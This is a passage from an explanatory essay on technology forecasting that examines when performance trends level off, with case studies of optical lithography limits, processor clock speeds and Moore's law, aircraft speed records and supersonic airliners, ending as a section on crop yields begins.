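| 10 | 50 | 7 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 15 | 92 | 76 | 6 | 92 |
| 20 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 |
| 25 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 924 |
| 30 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 35 | 100 | 999 | 9,241 | 9,241 |

The first three columns of levels show component curves, each of which flattens. The last column shows the overall trend, which rises tenfold every decade. An exponential fits its six values with an r² of 0.98, but growth is uneven. Performance nearly doubles from year 10 to year 15, then grows more than fivefold in the next five years as B takes over. Measurements taken only every five or ten years might suggest a steady exponential, while yearly measurements would look more like Sood and Tellis's staircase.

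In year 15, a forecaster studying approach A could correctly predict that A will never pass 100. A planner who took this as a forecast for the whole field would be wrong by a factor of 50 in year 30. This mistake would be easy to make in year 10, when B performs only about an eighth as well as A and C barely works, or in a real industry might not exist yet.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that the steady trend will continue. If C never arrives, the best available performance levels off near 1,000, but the last column of the table is unchanged until about year 25. The record of successful replacements by then gives no direct evidence of whether another one exists. The trend in the table depends on each new approach arriving on time with a high enough ceiling.

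*The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law and similar trends as many overlapping S-curves of this kind. Researchers must still decide where one curve ends and another begins. For example, they could treat optical lithography, which prints chip circuits with light, as one approach or as a succession of light sources and lenses. Magee and colleagues suggest in a working paper that exponential trends describe long-term change better when the data come from many designs.

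The supply of new components might itself follow a pattern. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) models invention as combining existing ideas into new ones, which makes the stock of ideas grow exponentially. The number of possible combinations is limited at any moment, so continued growth depends on new basic ideas from science. This would explain how an overall trend can outlast its components, but a forecaster would still need to know whether the next basic idea will arrive in time.

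### Which technologies get measured

The strongest objection to the databases is that they over-represent technologies that kept improving. Researchers can calculate a technology's rate of improvement only if somebody recorded its performance over a long period, and people have more reason to keep records of a technology that is succeeding. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) note that the domains with reliable measurements cover less than 15% of American patents. In some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, reliable measurements have rarely existed.

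Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 domains. More than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy institute. Only 12 of the 30 domains that Triulzi and Magee measured directly fall below that rate, so the measured sample appears to lean towards fast improvers. However, the estimates for the other domains come from a model, and a domain that improves slowly has not necessarily levelled off.

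Nagy and colleagues tried to limit such bias by including every series that met their conditions, and their database contains unglamorous products such as beer and refined sugar. But each series needed at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. They report that production rarely fell significantly in their sample, so it contains few technologies in decline.

Some data series also end too early to show whether a technology that was improving exponentially levelled off later. Triulzi and Magee's series for passenger aircraft ends in 1975, and their series for photolithography ends in 1986. To estimate how often technologies level off, researchers would have to choose a sample of technologies before knowing which would succeed, then keep measuring those that stopped improving.

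## Which predicted limits of computer chips were real?

Experts repeatedly predicted limits to optical lithography, the printing of chip circuits with light, but engineers kept getting past them. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, did level off, only two years after a senior industry figure had forecast that it would rise more than tenfold.

### How far could light go?

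To print a circuit, a chipmaker coats a wafer of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. A machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern, and a lens focuses the image on the resist. Developing the resist leaves the pattern on the wafer to guide the next step of manufacture. Smaller patterns fit more transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, on each chip. The smallest feature the machine can print, R, is

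R = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including resist chemistry, mask design and factory precision. Engineers can therefore print smaller features by shortening the wavelength, increasing NA or lowering k₁.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed the limit that experts derived from this formula in the late 1970s. They took k₁ to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167, and they expected difficulty with wavelengths below about 240 nanometres (billionths of a metre). These assumptions gave a smallest possible feature of 1 × 240 / 0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres.

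The low figure for the aperture came partly from a second requirement. No wafer is perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp for some distance above and below the surface. This depth of focus is D = k₂ · λ / NA², where k₂ is 0.5. Dividing it by R gives the chipmaker's margin for error:

D / R = k₂ / (k₁ · NA)

At the time, chipmakers wanted the depth of focus to be three times the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, that ruled out any aperture above 0.167. Shortening the wavelength leaves this ratio unchanged, so it looked like the only practical way to make features smaller. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

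The formula was sound, but the numbers in it could change. The aperture of 0.167 was typical of machines that focused light with mirrors, which are very difficult to build with larger apertures. Machines with glass lenses reached the market in 1978, and two Japanese newcomers, Nikon and Canon, soon made lenses with larger apertures than experts had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the size of the smallest feature, which permitted an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter control of production lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the accepted limit had fallen from 1,440 nanometres to about 200.

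Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people for her research on the industry. She argues that the error arose because engineers who had spent years refining one design no longer noticed the assumptions behind it. They treated the performance of current lenses, resists and factories as fixed, put it into a formula from physics, and got a limit that looked like a law of nature. Belief in the limit also influenced investment, and IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography. If the lens makers had stopped investing too, they might have made the limit real, as some disk-drive firms may have done with their components. Henderson studied a single technology whose predicted limits had proved wrong, so her work can't show how often such limits hold.

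### The limits that followed

The limit of 200 nanometres did not last either. In 1995 Gordon Moore of Intel told a lithography conference, in a speech called *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, that he could not see conventional optics going below 180 nanometres. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level" (1,000 nanometres), but he thought that this time the materials would force a change. Resor (2002), in *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit*, recalls that the plans of 1998 had optical lithography ending after 130 nanometres. Four years later, machines were already printing 130-nanometre features with a wavelength that the plans had assigned to 250-nanometre features. Lithographers joke that the death of their technology is always seven years away, according to SPIE's article *FAB Expectations* (2008).

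The most authoritative forecast was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which the chip industries of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States sponsored to coordinate their research. ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) predicted that lithography using light would work down to 65 nanometres but not at 45. The table lists this limit and earlier ones. The first in the table comes from Hardin, in *Lasers in lithography*.

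| Date of forecast | Smallest feature expected from light | How engineers got past it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1,250 nm | Larger aperture, lower k₁ | Hardin |
| About 1978 | 1,440 nm | Larger aperture, lower k₁ | Henderson |
| 1994 | 200 nm | Shorter wavelength, lower k₁ | Henderson |
| 1995 | 180 nm | Shorter wavelength, lower k₁ | Moore |
| 1998 | 130 nm | Shorter wavelength, larger aperture, lower k₁ | Resor |
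| 2001 | 65 nm | Aperture above 1, lower k₁ | ITRS |

Between the late 1970s and 2010, the wavelength used in production machines fell from 436 to 193 nanometres, which made features 2.3 times smaller. A fall in k₁ from about 1 to 0.27 made them 3.7 times smaller, and an increase in aperture from 0.167 to 1.35 made them 8 times smaller. The shorter wavelength contributed least, although the experts of 1978 had considered it the only practical way forward. The 2010 values come from Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*.

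The largest surprise after 2001 was the aperture. The industry had planned to move from 193-nanometre light to 157-nanometre light, which required lenses of crystalline calcium fluoride. Prototypes showed that the crystal bent light in two slightly different directions and spoiled the image, as Hofman (2023) recounts in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*. At a conference on the 157-nanometre machines in December 2001, engineers discussed filling the gap between lens and wafer with water instead of air. An aperture can't exceed 1 in air, because light at steeper angles reflects back into the lens. Water raises the maximum to 1.44, according to SPIE's *193nm immersion lithography*. The Dutch company ASML had a prototype working by autumn 2003 and brought the method into volume production in 2006 with an aperture of 1.2.

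The 2001 forecast had a basis in physics. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below a quarter, so even a perfect lens in air could not print features below 48 nanometres with 193-nanometre light. Levinson (2002), in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, also said that a replacement would be necessary "without some invention". The invention was an old idea. Microscope makers had used liquids in this way since the 1880s, and researchers had suggested it for lithography in the 1980s. Lithographers knew of it but considered it impractical until problems arose with 157-nanometre lenses.

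The roadmap predicted when chip features would shrink much more accurately than how they would be made. It scheduled 45 nanometres for 2010, and Rothschild reported in June of that year that factories had reached that size. Planners could rely on the forecast for feature size, but not for deciding whether to invest in lenses or electron beams.

The minimum value of k₁ applies only to a single exposure, so chipmakers then got around it by printing dense patterns in two stages, with the second set of lines between the first. One version lowered the effective k₁ to 0.15, which corresponds to features of about 21 nanometres. The extra steps raised costs, and any misalignment between the two patterns could spoil the chip. Rothschild noted that the industry had twice failed when it extrapolated from a recent success, first to 157-nanometre light and then to liquids denser than water. He therefore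 warned against assuming that adding more exposures would shrink features below 23 nanometres.

### Why the replacements came late

Forecasts of what would replace conventional light were wrong too. The first X-ray machines aimed to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres, but by 1994 X-ray machines would have had to print features of 100 nanometres to beat the latest lenses. Ion beams, X-rays and one form of electron-beam printing were all out of contention by 2002. Improving existing equipment had always been cheaper than replacing it, according to *Limits of Lithography* (2001).

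The eventual successor was extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum. According to Yen's *EUV lithography*, researchers began work on EUV in the mid-1980s. Resor expected factories would probably need it by 2009 but warned that nobody had a powerful enough light source. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (2019) says its EUV process, the first in commercial use, entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019.

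New machines replaced conventional light for the finest work about four decades after the first forecasts of its limits, but the older machines remained in use alongside them. Hofman, writing for ASML, which sells both, reported in 2023 that demand for immersion machines was at a record high.

### Clock speed: the limit that held

Processor clocks ran at tens of megahertz (millions of steps a second) in the late 1980s and at more than 2 gigahertz (GHz, billions of steps a second) in early 2002. That April, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast 30 GHz and 10 billion transistors by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) recalls the forecast and itself extrapolates the trend to about 10 GHz. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004. Ten years later, no standard commercial processor had doubled that speed. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024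 could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, 63% faster than the 2004 chip.

The reason is heat. Switching a transistor takes energy, and the power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the switching circuits take up per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. All of that power turns into heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how engineers could keep raising the frequency without making chips hotter, an approach now known as Dennard scaling. The trick was to reduce the voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions. The table shows what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, with each value as a multiple of its value in the previous generation.

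| | Voltage also falls by 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

As long as the voltage fell with each generation of chips, twice as many transistors could fit in the same area and run 43% faster without producing more heat in total. At a constant voltage, the same improvements doubled the heat per square millimetre.

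The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, and engineers who lower the supply voltage also have to lower the threshold to keep switching fast. A small current still flows below the threshold, and at room temperature it grows at least tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The physics of heat sets the 60-millivolt figure, so better manufacturing can't remove the problem in an ordinary transistor. The insulating layer had also become so thin that current leaked through it. By the early 2000s leakage was consuming a large share of the power in fast chips, and supply voltages settled at around one volt.

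At a fixed voltage, the power a chip needs is proportional to its clock speed. A desktop processor of 2004 used about 100 watts at 3.8 GHz, so running the same design at 30 GHz would have taken roughly 800 watts. The actual figure would have been higher, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. If voltage had to rise in proportion to clock speed, doubling the clock speed would take eight times the power.

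### The warning before the plateau

At a conference in 1999, Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart of the heat per unit of area of successive processors. The chart also marked the levels for a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. The trend could not continue for long. Gelsinger repeated the warning in a conference speech in early 2001, a year before he forecast 30 GHz.

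He could believe both because the chart did not show how the conflict would end. Either clock speeds would stop rising or engineers would find a way to use less power, as they had before. In the early 1990s the fastest computers used bipolar transistors, which ran so hot that some needed elaborate water cooling. Manufacturers then switched to CMOS transistors, which used far less power. In 2004 no comparable replacement was ready. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor that October and turned to chips with several processing cores, which do more work in parallel at moderate speeds. From 2007 new insulating materials reduced one kind of current leakage, but clock speeds did not return to their earlier rate of growth.

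Pollack identified the cause of the plateau five years in advance, a considerable success. But his warning was not a full forecast, because a chart of rising heat does not show the clock speed at which chips will level off. His colleagues also had good reason to discount warnings about physical limits, given the history of lithography.

Lithographers had more ways around their predicted limit than processor designers did. They could change every term in the resolution formula, and when k₁ neared its minimum they could expose the wafer twice. Processor designers could still reduce capacitance, but to keep raising frequency they needed to lower the voltage, and temperature restricted how far they could do so. The ceiling near 4 GHz was also partly commercial. Enthusiasts have run desktop processors at about 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium. Ordinary buyers would not pay for such cooling,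 and they accepted additional cores instead of faster chips, so chipmakers had less reason to keep raising clock speeds.

### Moore's own forecasts

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, so it could continue after clock speeds stalled. In 1965, Moore observed that the number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year. He forecast that this would continue until 1975, when a chip would have about 64,000. The industry came close. The densest chip he plotted for 1975, a memory chip, had about 32,000.

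That year he also made one of the few correct forecasts of a slowdown in the industry's history. He attributed about half of the growth since 1959 to larger chips and finer lines, and the rest to "cleverness", meaning design changes that packed components more tightly. But the new memory had almost no unused space left, so further design changes could add little more. He concluded that growth would slow from doubling every year to doubling about every two years.

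Moore got the timing wrong because he knew Intel was developing two larger memories of the same type, so he predicted the slowdown would start five years later than his calculation implied. But particles from the chips' own packaging turned out to corrupt the stored data, and Intel never brought the new memories to market. The slowdown began immediately, as the calculation had implied. Moore described his mistake in 1995, adding that the later pace was slightly faster than he had forecast and closely matched the combined trend of larger chips and finer lines.

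A second source of growth, larger chips, ran out around 2002. Transistor counts had been doubling every 18 months for more than two decades. Resor reports that Paolo Gargini, the chairman of ITRS, said in a talk that chips could no longer get larger because lenses could not expose a bigger area. Manufacturers would now have to rely on finer lines to double the count every two years. The 2001 roadmap accordingly kept the size of a new high-volume processor at 280 square millimetres in every year to 2016. The doubling time had thus lengthened twice, from one year to 18 months and then to two years, but people still called the trend Moore's law.

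### When will Moore's law end?

Most forecasts of a limit to computer chips have relied on either physics or cost. NIST, the American measurement institute, said in slides from around 1999 that the industry's existing path was "destined to end by about 2010" because of physics, cost or both. The 2008 SPIE article predicted that features would reach the scale of atoms, about 1 nanometre, in the mid-2040s. But at the rate of shrinkage it gives, the 37-nanometre features of the time would have reached 1 nanometre before 2030. The date for reaching even a firm physical limit can therefore be uncertain by fifteen years.

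Moore came to think that cost would stop progress before physics did. A typical machine for making chips cost $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The industry's sales had been 0.1% of world output in 1986, and he projected that on trend they would be 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and all of it by mid-century. Sales growth therefore had to slow, which would also slow growth in the money for new equipment.

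Sales did fall below that trend. In 2008 they were about $250 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world output. But features kept shrinking, partly because the cost was concentrated in fewer companies. More than 20 firms made lithography machines in the early 1980s, but by 2008 only three still made the most advanced ones. Many chip companies gave up their factories and paid specialists such as TSMC to make their chips. Moore was right about the financial pressure, but it changed the structure of the industry before it stopped features from shrinking.

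Forecasters also misjudged how much the surviving chipmakers would pay. Laser Focus World's *Moore's Law thrives* (2003) reported that a $50 million EUV machine seemed to signal "the end of the line", but disputed this view. The newest EUV machines, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, cost $400 million each, according to Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. In July 2026 Intel was using them for some of its processors in high-volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

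Cost does now seem to be affecting the pace. Lapedus reports that TSMC has no near-term plans to use these machines because they are too expensive. Samsung has moved its next major process, 1.4 nanometres, to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*. (Such names are now labels for generations and no longer give the size of any feature.)

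Whether Moore's law has ended depends on the measure. Density is still rising, but much more slowly. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production at the end of 2025, about three years after its 3-nanometre process, and increased chip density by about 15%, according to the company. Under the old trend, density would have nearly tripled in that time.

The cost of each transistor, which was central to Moore's original argument, may have stopped falling much earlier. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures in which it had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s. Such estimates depend on confidential prices, and Intel maintained during the 2010s that its costs per transistor were still falling. A flat cost would be a sharp break with the past, since Moore estimated in 1995 that the cost had fallen by a factor of about ten million in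 35 years.

The number of transistors in a finished product has kept growing quickly. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion on one piece of silicon. Its successor, Blackwell, shipped in large volumes in 2025 and has 208 billion on two. Each piece holds only 30% more than the H100, and the rest of the increase comes from joining two together. Similarly, work that a program can divide among many cores has sped up far more than work that must run one step at a time.

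Gelsinger forecast in 2002 that chips would have 10 billion transistors and run at 30 GHz by 2010. Chips reached that transistor count around 2015, five years late, but no commercial processor has come close to 30 GHz.

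## Did anyone foresee that aircraft would stop getting faster?

On 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 3,530 km/h over California. No crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially gone faster since. Airliners had reached their usual cruising speed almost two decades earlier, when the first large jets entered service. In 1960 a group of engineers forecast the plateau in record speed and came close. Most governments and manufacturers failed to foresee the plateau in airliner speed, and spent heavily on supersonic airliners that few airlines bought.

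| End of year | Official speed record (km/h) | Record holder | Approximate cruising speed of a leading airliner (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 110 | Blériot XI | No airliners yet |
| 1920 | 313 | Nieuport-Delage 29 | 160 (Airco DH.16) |
| 1930 | 576 | Supermarine S.6 | 170 (Fokker F.VII) |
| 1940 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 330 (Douglas DC-3) |
| 1950 | 1,080 | F-86 Sabre | 500 (Lockheed Constellation) |
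| 1960 | 2,456 | F-106 Delta Dart | 900 (Boeing 707) |
| 1970 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12A | 930 (Boeing 747) |
| 1980 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 | 930 (Boeing 747) |
| 2026 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 | 900 (Boeing 787) |

From 1910 to 1960 the aircraft speed record grew by about 6.4% a year, doubling every eleven years. At that rate it would have reached 8,500 km/h in 1980 and about 148,000 km/h in 2026, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

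Rocket aircraft belong in a separate category because they carry their own oxygen and burn their fuel within minutes. The X-15, which a bomber carried aloft and dropped, reached 7,274 km/h in October 1967, and no other crewed aeroplane has matched it. Spacecraft are faster still, and the Space Shuttle Columbia was travelling at about 28,000 km/h when it re-entered the atmosphere in 1981. So whether flight stopped getting faster in 1967, in 1976 or not at all depends on which vehicles count.

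### Three obstacles to speed

The first obstacle was the propeller. Its tips move forward with the aircraft while also going round, so their speed through the air is

tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²)

Here V is the aircraft's speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. A propeller 3.4 metres across, turning 1,400 times a minute on an aircraft flying at 755 km/h, has a tip speed of about 326 metres per second. The speed of sound at sea level is about 340 metres per second. If the same aircraft flew at 900 km/h with the propeller turning at the same rate, the tips would be supersonic, and their shock waves would waste much of the engine's power. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft is a component curve that flattened for this reason. It was 755 km/h in 1939, and a racing aircraft reached 855 km/h in 2017, an improvement of 13% in 78 years.

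Jet engines removed that obstacle, but aircraft then met another, the rise in drag near the speed of sound. Close to Mach 1 (the Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound), shock waves form on the aircraft and can more than double its drag coefficient, the number that relates drag to speed, size and air density. Thinner, swept-back wings delay the increase, and enough thrust will push an aircraft through it, but some of the increase always remains. A Boeing 747 gets roughly 17 kilograms of lift for each kilogram of drag, whereas Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, got about 7 at Mach 2. Airliners cruise at around Mach 0.85 because drag rises steeply just above that.

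The third obstacle is heat. Air that comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft, or inside its engines, warms to

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and M is the Mach number. The warming rises with the square of speed. The table applies the formula to air at −56°C, typical of high altitude, and adds the time needed to cover the 5,550 kilometres from London to New York at a constant speed.

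| Mach number | Speed (km/h) | Temperature at the nose | Flight time | Time saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 903 | −25°C | 6.1 hours | |
| 2 | 2,124 | 117°C | 2.6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 3,186 | 333°C | 1.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 4 | 4,248 | 637°C | 1.3 hours | 26 minutes |

National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that a passenger on Concorde's last flight noticed the windows felt warm at Mach 2. Aluminium weakens at temperatures not far above Concorde's, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium. The SR-71's engines could not take in air hotter than 427°C, which by the formula corresponds to about Mach 3.3.

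### What passengers would pay for

The last column of the table shows the economic problem. Going from Mach 3 to Mach 4 makes the aircraft about 300°C hotter and saves a passenger less than half an hour. Even the large saving at Mach 2 is a smaller share of the door-to-door journey than of the flight, because a faster aircraft doesn't shorten the trip to the airport.

Fuel made that saving expensive. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as an early 747, but it had about 100 seats instead of about 400. If a supersonic ticket costs $2,000 more and saves three and a half hours, it makes sense only for travellers who value their time at more than $570 an hour. There were enough of them to keep Concorde flying between London, Paris and New York until 2003, but not enough to fill hundreds of aircraft.

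Sonic booms then ruled out many of the routes. Shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge on their way down and sound like thunder on the ground, all along the flight path. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with them. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The FAA's purpose was to protect people from booms, not to limit speed as such, according to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

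The ban was only one reason airlines lost interest. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect and before oil prices rose that autumn. They could foresee the ban, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but Pan Am also objected to Concorde's high running costs and small payload.

### Forecasts that extended the trend

The best-known use of a trend curve in this field comes from a story told by the rocket engineer and writer G. Harry Stine. He said that in 1953 the US Air Force's research office plotted the top speeds of vehicles and extended the curve, which reached orbital speed within about four years and the speed needed to reach the Moon soon afterwards. The Soviet Union did launch Sputnik in 1957 and hit the Moon with a probe in 1959. The story may have been embellished, but even if it is accurate, it supports the curve only as a forecast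 for vehicles in general. Anyone who used the curve to plan aircraft would have expected speeds about eight times as high as aircraft ever reached.

Defence forecasters understood that progress with one approach could level off while the overall trend continued. They also knew to look for a theoretical limit, and in the 1970s some gave the speed of light as the limit on velocity. That is about 300,000 times the SR-71's speed record, too high to be useful in planning aircraft.

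Ralph Lenz worked on forecasts for the Air Force and wrote *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959), one of the first systematic accounts of such methods. He used the speed of combat aircraft to forecast the speed of transport aircraft, which had followed the same path some years behind. Speed records suggest that this was reasonable. The record passed 500 km/h in 1928, and airliners followed in the late 1940s. It passed 900 km/h in 1945, and the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Jets passed Concorde's cruising speed in 1958, and Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, a similar delay. The method would therefore have given a good date for the first supersonic airliners in regular service, but it would not have predicted that airlines would buy so few.

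Forecasts of how many supersonic airliners would be sold were much worse. In 1967 the FAA expected a market for about 500 American ones by 1990, even if sonic booms kept them off most routes over land. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 delivery slots for Boeing's 2707 by 1969, and airlines also held options on more than 70 Concordes. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, before Boeing had completed one. The British and French state airlines ended up with a total of 14 Concordes, and the Soviet Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights.

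Manufacturers knew about the obstacles. Romberg, in a paper written for Boeing no later than 1961, listed economics and sonic boom among the main problems, but still expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic. Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could turn it into a freighter once passengers had moved to faster aircraft, and thought it might sell about 400. It built 1,574, the last in 2022. The firm assumed that engineers would overcome the obstacles to supersonic travel, as they had overcome the limits of the propeller.

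### The people who got it right

The Aerospace Industries Association's *1960 Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements*, written by the American manufacturers' trade body's technical committees, predicted that the speed of aircraft in continuous flight would "level off" at about Mach 4 within ten years. The committees reasoned that cooling systems would weigh too much above that speed. They expected uncrewed aircraft to tolerate more heat, and vehicles re-entering from space to keep reaching higher temperatures as materials improved.

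This forecast, made before the plateau, specified a measure, a level and a date. The level, Mach 4, is about 4,250 km/h at high altitude, 20% above the eventual record. The date was even more accurate, because the record rose by only 6% after 1965. Extending the earlier trend would have given about 4,600 km/h for 1970, close to the committees' figure, but would not have predicted the levelling off.

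The committees had an advantage over outsiders because their members worked for the companies designing the next generation of aircraft, and Lockheed was already developing the SR-71's secret predecessor. The report excluded classified information, but existing plans probably still influenced its forecast for the coming decade. The forecast also went no further than 1970, so it did not predict a plateau of fifty years.

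The industry had been more optimistic in public a few years earlier. An issue of *Planes* from about 1957, published by the same trade body under its earlier name, the Aircraft Industries Association, discussed alloys for aircraft flying at up to 2,200 miles an hour and described overcoming the heat barrier as a matter of "when, not if". That speed, 3,540 km/h, is almost exactly the record that still stands. *Planes* (1958) described Dyna-Soar, a crewed Air Force glider with the potential to reach orbit, which the government cancelled in 1963 before it flew.

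The most persistent correct forecaster for airliners was Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute. From the early 1960s he argued that people would not accept sonic booms over land, and that supersonic airliners would be unprofitable without overland routes. In 1970 a group of prominent American economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed public funding for the American supersonic airliner. They were judging whether it deserved a subsidy, which is easier than forecasting airliner speeds for half a century, but their reasoning supported the correct forecast.

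The blogger Scott Alexander claims in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about AI, that experts could have predicted the plateau in the speed record. A smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, he writes, and a smart economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next technology. (A ramjet compresses air by its own forward motion, without a turbine.)

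The engineering half needs correcting, because 3,500 km/h was not a limit on ramjets. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, had already exceeded Mach 4 in the 1950s. The SR-71 used turbojets that sent some of their air around the core at high speed, and the temperatures its engines and airframe could withstand limited its speed. A good engineer in 1960 could have estimated how quickly weight and cost would rise with speed, as the committees did, but not a precise speed at which progress had to stop.

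The economist's task was harder than Alexander suggests, because the main buyers of faster aircraft were air forces. They wanted to deliver bombs and take photographs without being shot down, and by the early 1960s ballistic missiles and satellites could do much of that work at far higher speeds. An economist who studied only the cost of faster aircraft would have missed the main reason governments stopped paying for them. Equally capable people also reached the opposite conclusion about airliners. Boeing's engineers designed one for Mach 2.7, and the FAA's analysts forecast sales of 500. Alexander is right that the information existed, but a planner in 1965 would still have had to decide to believe Lundberg rather than Boeing.

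### Could the plateau end?

The US ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal it and to finish new noise standards by June 2027. The FAA's 2026 proposal would let an aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about eighteen times that strong. *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) reports that environmental groups want the FAA to keep the ban, and that acoustics specialists object that pressure is a poor measure of how loud or annoying a boom is.

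One way to meet the limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which can bend a weak shock wave back upwards before it reaches the ground. In still air this works up to roughly Mach 1.15, the ratio of the speed of sound near the ground (340 m/s) to the speed of sound at cruising altitude (295 m/s). An airliner could then fly over land at about 1,220 km/h, a third faster than today's airliners but little more than half as fast as Concorde.

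NASA is testing another method with the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to make a quieter sonic boom. It first flew in October 2025 and reached Mach 1.53 within a year, with acoustic tests still to come, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

Cost will be harder to change than the law. The American company Boom Supersonic plans a 60-to-80-seat airliner, Overture, and fired a prototype of the engine's core for the first time on 21 November 2026. InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026) reports that the company intends to sell a version of the engine for generating electricity before the one for aircraft. Boom's target for Overture is 2029, but the head of United Airlines said in October that it would take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its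 2029 Target* (2026).

A plateau that depends on cost and law can end when either changes, but this one has lasted fifty years. If Boom's Overture succeeded, it would fly twice as fast as today's airliners. It would still be about 16% slower than Concorde, because Boom has chosen a lower speed to save fuel and reduce noise. The SR-71's record speed would still be almost twice Overture's.

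## How long does it take to notice that crop yields have stopped rising?

Crop yields are probably the best data for testing how quickly anyone can detect a plateau. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has annual figures for most countries back to 1961, so researchers can compare dozens of records for the same crop over the same years. Governments keep measuring harvests whether or not yields are improving, which avoids some of the bias towards successful technologies. Unlike speed records, yields can also fall, so bad years and flat decades show up in the data. The drawback is that weather can change a country's yield in one season by as much as several years of progress would.

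Agronomists can also estimate a ceiling for yields without extrapolating a trend. This ceiling, called yield potential, is what a crop variety would produce if it had ample water and nutrients, lost nothing to pests, weeds or disease, and was limited only by sunlight, temperature and carbon dioxide. For crops without irrigation, the estimate also accounts for rainfall. The yield gap is the difference between this potential and what farmers harvest. Silva, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments*, measured the gap for 141 wheat harvests from individual fields in Flevoland, a productive Dutch province. The simulated potential averaged 11.4 tonnes per hectare and farmers harvested 8.5, a gap of about a quarter. Shortages of water and nitrogen explained only 0.6 tonnes of the gap.

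### Fourteen harvests

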